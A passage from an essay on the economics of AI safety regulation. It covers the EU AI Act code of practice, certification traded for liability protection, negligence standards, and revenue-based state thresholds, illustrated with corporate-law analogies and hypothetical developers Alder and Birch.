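Two other opt-outs show how investors respond. In April 1990 Pennsylvania passed one of the strictest American laws against hostile takeovers. It could, for example, make an unsuccessful bidder hand over its profits from selling the target's shares. The law protected managers at shareholders' expense, because bidders usually offer more than the market price. Boards had 90 days to opt out of its main provisions.

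In *State Intervention in the Market for Corporate Control* (1992), Samuel Szewczyk and George Tsetsekos used an event study to estimate that the law cost shareholders in Pennsylvania companies about $4 billion. Companies that opted out had positive abnormal returns when they announced the decision, so their shareholders recovered some of the loss.

Those gains are hard to generalise because companies chose whether to opt out. Opting out also signalled to investors that a board would listen to them or didn't fear a takeover bid, and either signal could have raised the share price. Boards under strong pressure from pension funds may have been the most likely to opt out. Investors might also have guessed some decisions in advance, in which case the announcement returns would understate the benefit. Still, investors evidently noticed a legal cost once they could see which companies had escaped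 it. An AI developer that left a costly safety scheme might also see its share price rise, unless investors thought the scheme prevented expensive accidents.

The other choice is closer to a voluntary safety audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an outside auditor to check a listed company's internal controls over its financial reports. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies, broadly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, but some of them pay for the audit anyway.

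In *The Effect of Voluntary Internal Control Audits on the Cost of Capital* (2013), Cory Cassell, Linda Myers and Jian Zhou found that companies that chose the audit could raise money more cheaply. These companies recover audit costs through better terms from investors and lenders. For instance, a company that borrows $20 million at an interest rate half a percentage point lower saves $100,000 a year towards the auditor's fee.

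Companies with sound controls have little to fear from an auditor, though, and lenders might have charged them less even without an audit. Companies that expect to raise money soon also have the most reason to pay for one. Statistical corrections can only partly remove these differences between companies that choose an audit and those that don't. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) avoids much of the problem by using the $75 million limit below which companies could delay compliance with the internal-control rules. He found that having to comply reduced the market value of small companies. The audit may well be worth buying for companies that choose it but not for those required to have it.

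### The European code: an optional way to meet a compulsory duty

The European Union's AI Act places duties on every developer that sells a general-purpose model there. Developers may show that they meet these duties by following an optional code of practice, published in July 2025. The code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

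More than two dozen companies signed the code within a few weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

| Company | What it signed | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | All three chapters | Follow the code |
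| xAI | Safety and security | Show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties |
| Meta | Nothing | Show by other means that it meets all the duties that apply to it |

Meta therefore saves less by refusing to sign the code than it would by refusing a purely voluntary pledge. It avoids whatever the code asks for beyond the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it complies with the Act and persuade officials to accept it. The European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and warned that other developers might receive more requests for information. If the Commission follows through, signatories will recover part of their costs in saved staff time.

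In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A limited search found no published decision since then that treats Meta or xAI more harshly than a company that signed the whole code. Even if one appears, the harsher treatment may have little to do with whether the company signed, because developers that already met most of the code had the least reason to refuse it, and officials would have fewer questions for them anyway.

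### Accepting oversight in return for protection from lawsuits

Some American proposals offer developers a clearer reward for opting in. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its users cause by misusing its models, but would keep its other legal duties, such as those under civil-rights law. Similarly, under an early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

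This could get Birch to match Alder's safeguards without forcing it to, because both would want the protection. Ball also wants the private bodies to compete on cost and methods. A developer might then pick the least demanding one, so his proposal includes measures against such a race to the bottom.

The people harmed by misuse could end up paying for the reward. Suppose misuse of Alder's model causes $40 million of harm in an average year. Certification requires safeguards that cost $10 million and cut the harm to $15 million. Alder could adopt the same safeguards without seeking certification, and the damages it owes would then fall in proportion to the harm. The result depends on how much of the harm courts would make Alder pay for.

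| Damages Alder expects to pay without safeguards | If no protection is on offer | If certification brings full protection | Harm that victims bear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | No safeguards | Alder doesn't join | $35 million either way |
| $15 million | No safeguards | Alder joins | Falls from $25 million to $15 million |
| $35 million | Safeguards anyway | Alder joins | Rises from $2 million to $15 million |

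In the middle case, the safeguards alone would save Alder about $9 million in damages, less than they cost. Full protection saves it $15 million, so it joins and everyone gains. If courts are lenient, Alder has no liability to be protected from. If they are strict, it would have adopted the safeguards anyway, and the protection just moves $13 million of losses from Alder to its victims.

Workers' compensation handles this problem by guaranteeing injured workers a payment when it takes away their right to sue. Victims of AI misuse would get nothing comparable unless the law also set up a fund or required insurance.

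### How one company's practice becomes another's legal duty

Courts can make a firm pay damages for not taking a precaution, even if no law requires it. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and common practice in the industry is one guide to what is reasonable, but not the only one. In 1932 an American court held that a tugboat's owner had fallen short of reasonable care by operating it without a working radio receiver, although going without one was common. According to Kierans and colleagues, the court decided this because a radio cost little compared with the value of the cargo lost.

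The same reasoning could apply to Birch. Suppose somebody uses its model to cause an accident, and the victims' lawyers show that Alder runs a filter that would have blocked the request. They could also point to voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. If the court decides that a reasonable developer would have had the filter, Birch pays damages. Other developers would then have good reason to install one before they are sued.

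If a classifier costs $48 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, as estimated earlier, the classifier is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. A court would struggle to decide whether it does, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds, as there was for storm damage to cargo in 1932.

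Fryc writes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that frameworks such as NIST's are becoming "de facto legal requirements", but the cases he cites support only the weaker claim that courts have accepted voluntary guidelines as evidence of reasonable care, without treating them as conclusive. Most of those cases concern ordinary products and accidents. Victims of an AI disaster would also have to prove that the missing safeguard caused their losses, and the developer would need enough money left to pay them.

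Following the standard doesn't guarantee Alder protection, either. Fryc describes manufacturers that met industry standards and still did not escape punitive damages, in one case because the company had resisted a safer design to save money. Victims' lawyers, as well as the FTC, could use a developer's broken public commitment against it, which could tempt cautious companies to promise less.

Some states now write voluntary standards into their laws. Texas gives a company a defence if it complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. California and New York require large frontier developers to disclose how they use such standards, which makes it easier to compare a careless company with its competitors. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product-liability claims if they tested their systems according to industry best practice and sent the state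 a data sheet on the results. This would lower legal costs only for developers that adopt these practices.

### State laws that begin at a certain size

California, New York and Illinois now require at least the largest developers to do the basic safety work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report comparing nine sets of rules and commitments, finds the same four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks.

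California's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law has a similar threshold. Companies above these thresholds must comply whether or not they signed a pledge, so the laws partly equalize costs between companies that signed and those that didn't, which the pledges did not do.

The three laws differ most on outside evaluation. Legislators in New York and California considered requiring it but dropped the idea, so developers there only have to disclose whether they use it. Illinois requires it. If the Illinois law covers a large developer that stayed out of the White House accord, that developer may have to pay for much the same audit as the signatories.

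### Do the rules favour large incumbents?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want laws their smaller competitors can't afford. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London said in the same article that the companies had real worries about safety as well as "commercial anxiety" about cheap Chinese models that customers can download and run themselves.

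AI Central, a blog with a firm view on the issue, applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to the accord and argues that turning it into law would favour the firms that signed it. CSIS gives this some support, observing that the state laws that passed were those that mirrored existing industry practice.

The developers' record doesn't fit the accusation perfectly. SB 1047, California's earlier and much stricter bill, would probably have hurt newcomers more, so companies that only wanted to burden their competitors would have had reason to support it. Yet CSIS notes significant industry opposition to the bill before the governor vetoed it. Developers may instead prefer rules strict enough to trouble a smaller competitor but loose enough not to disrupt their own plans, which is roughly what critics say about the accord.

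The size limits answer a large part of the objection. Suppose an audit and the paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share with a $500 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | None |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The start-up that would have suffered most is below the size limit and pays nothing, but a developer just above the limit still gives up about 80 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest company does. Giving medium-sized developers fewer duties would narrow that gap.

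Size limits can also discourage growth. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found signs that some American companies stayed small to avoid the audit of internal controls. This is probably a minor problem for frontier AI, because a developer close to $500 million in revenue would be unlikely to turn customers away to save $5 million.

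Ball raises a more serious problem with limits based on computing power. As training becomes cheaper, a fixed limit covers more developers, including some that can't afford to comply. He would regulate the few companies at the frontier instead of setting a threshold for models. California's revenue limit already partly does this.

Neither approach helps a large developer that lets people download its models. Ball points out that such a developer often can't monitor how people use the models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. If a law required safeguards that keep working after release, this developer might have to change its whole business, while a competitor selling access through its own servers could comply by adding a filter. The three state laws mostly avoid the problem by letting each developer write its own framework.

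Small developers can still bear some of the cost, because a legal exemption doesn't bind courts or customers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could lose a negligence case for lacking a safeguard that its larger competitors use, or lose a bank's business for lacking an audit. The tugboat case offers it some protection in court. The judges in that case weighed the price of the radio against the cargo at risk, so a start-up whose model can do little harm would have a good argument for spending less.
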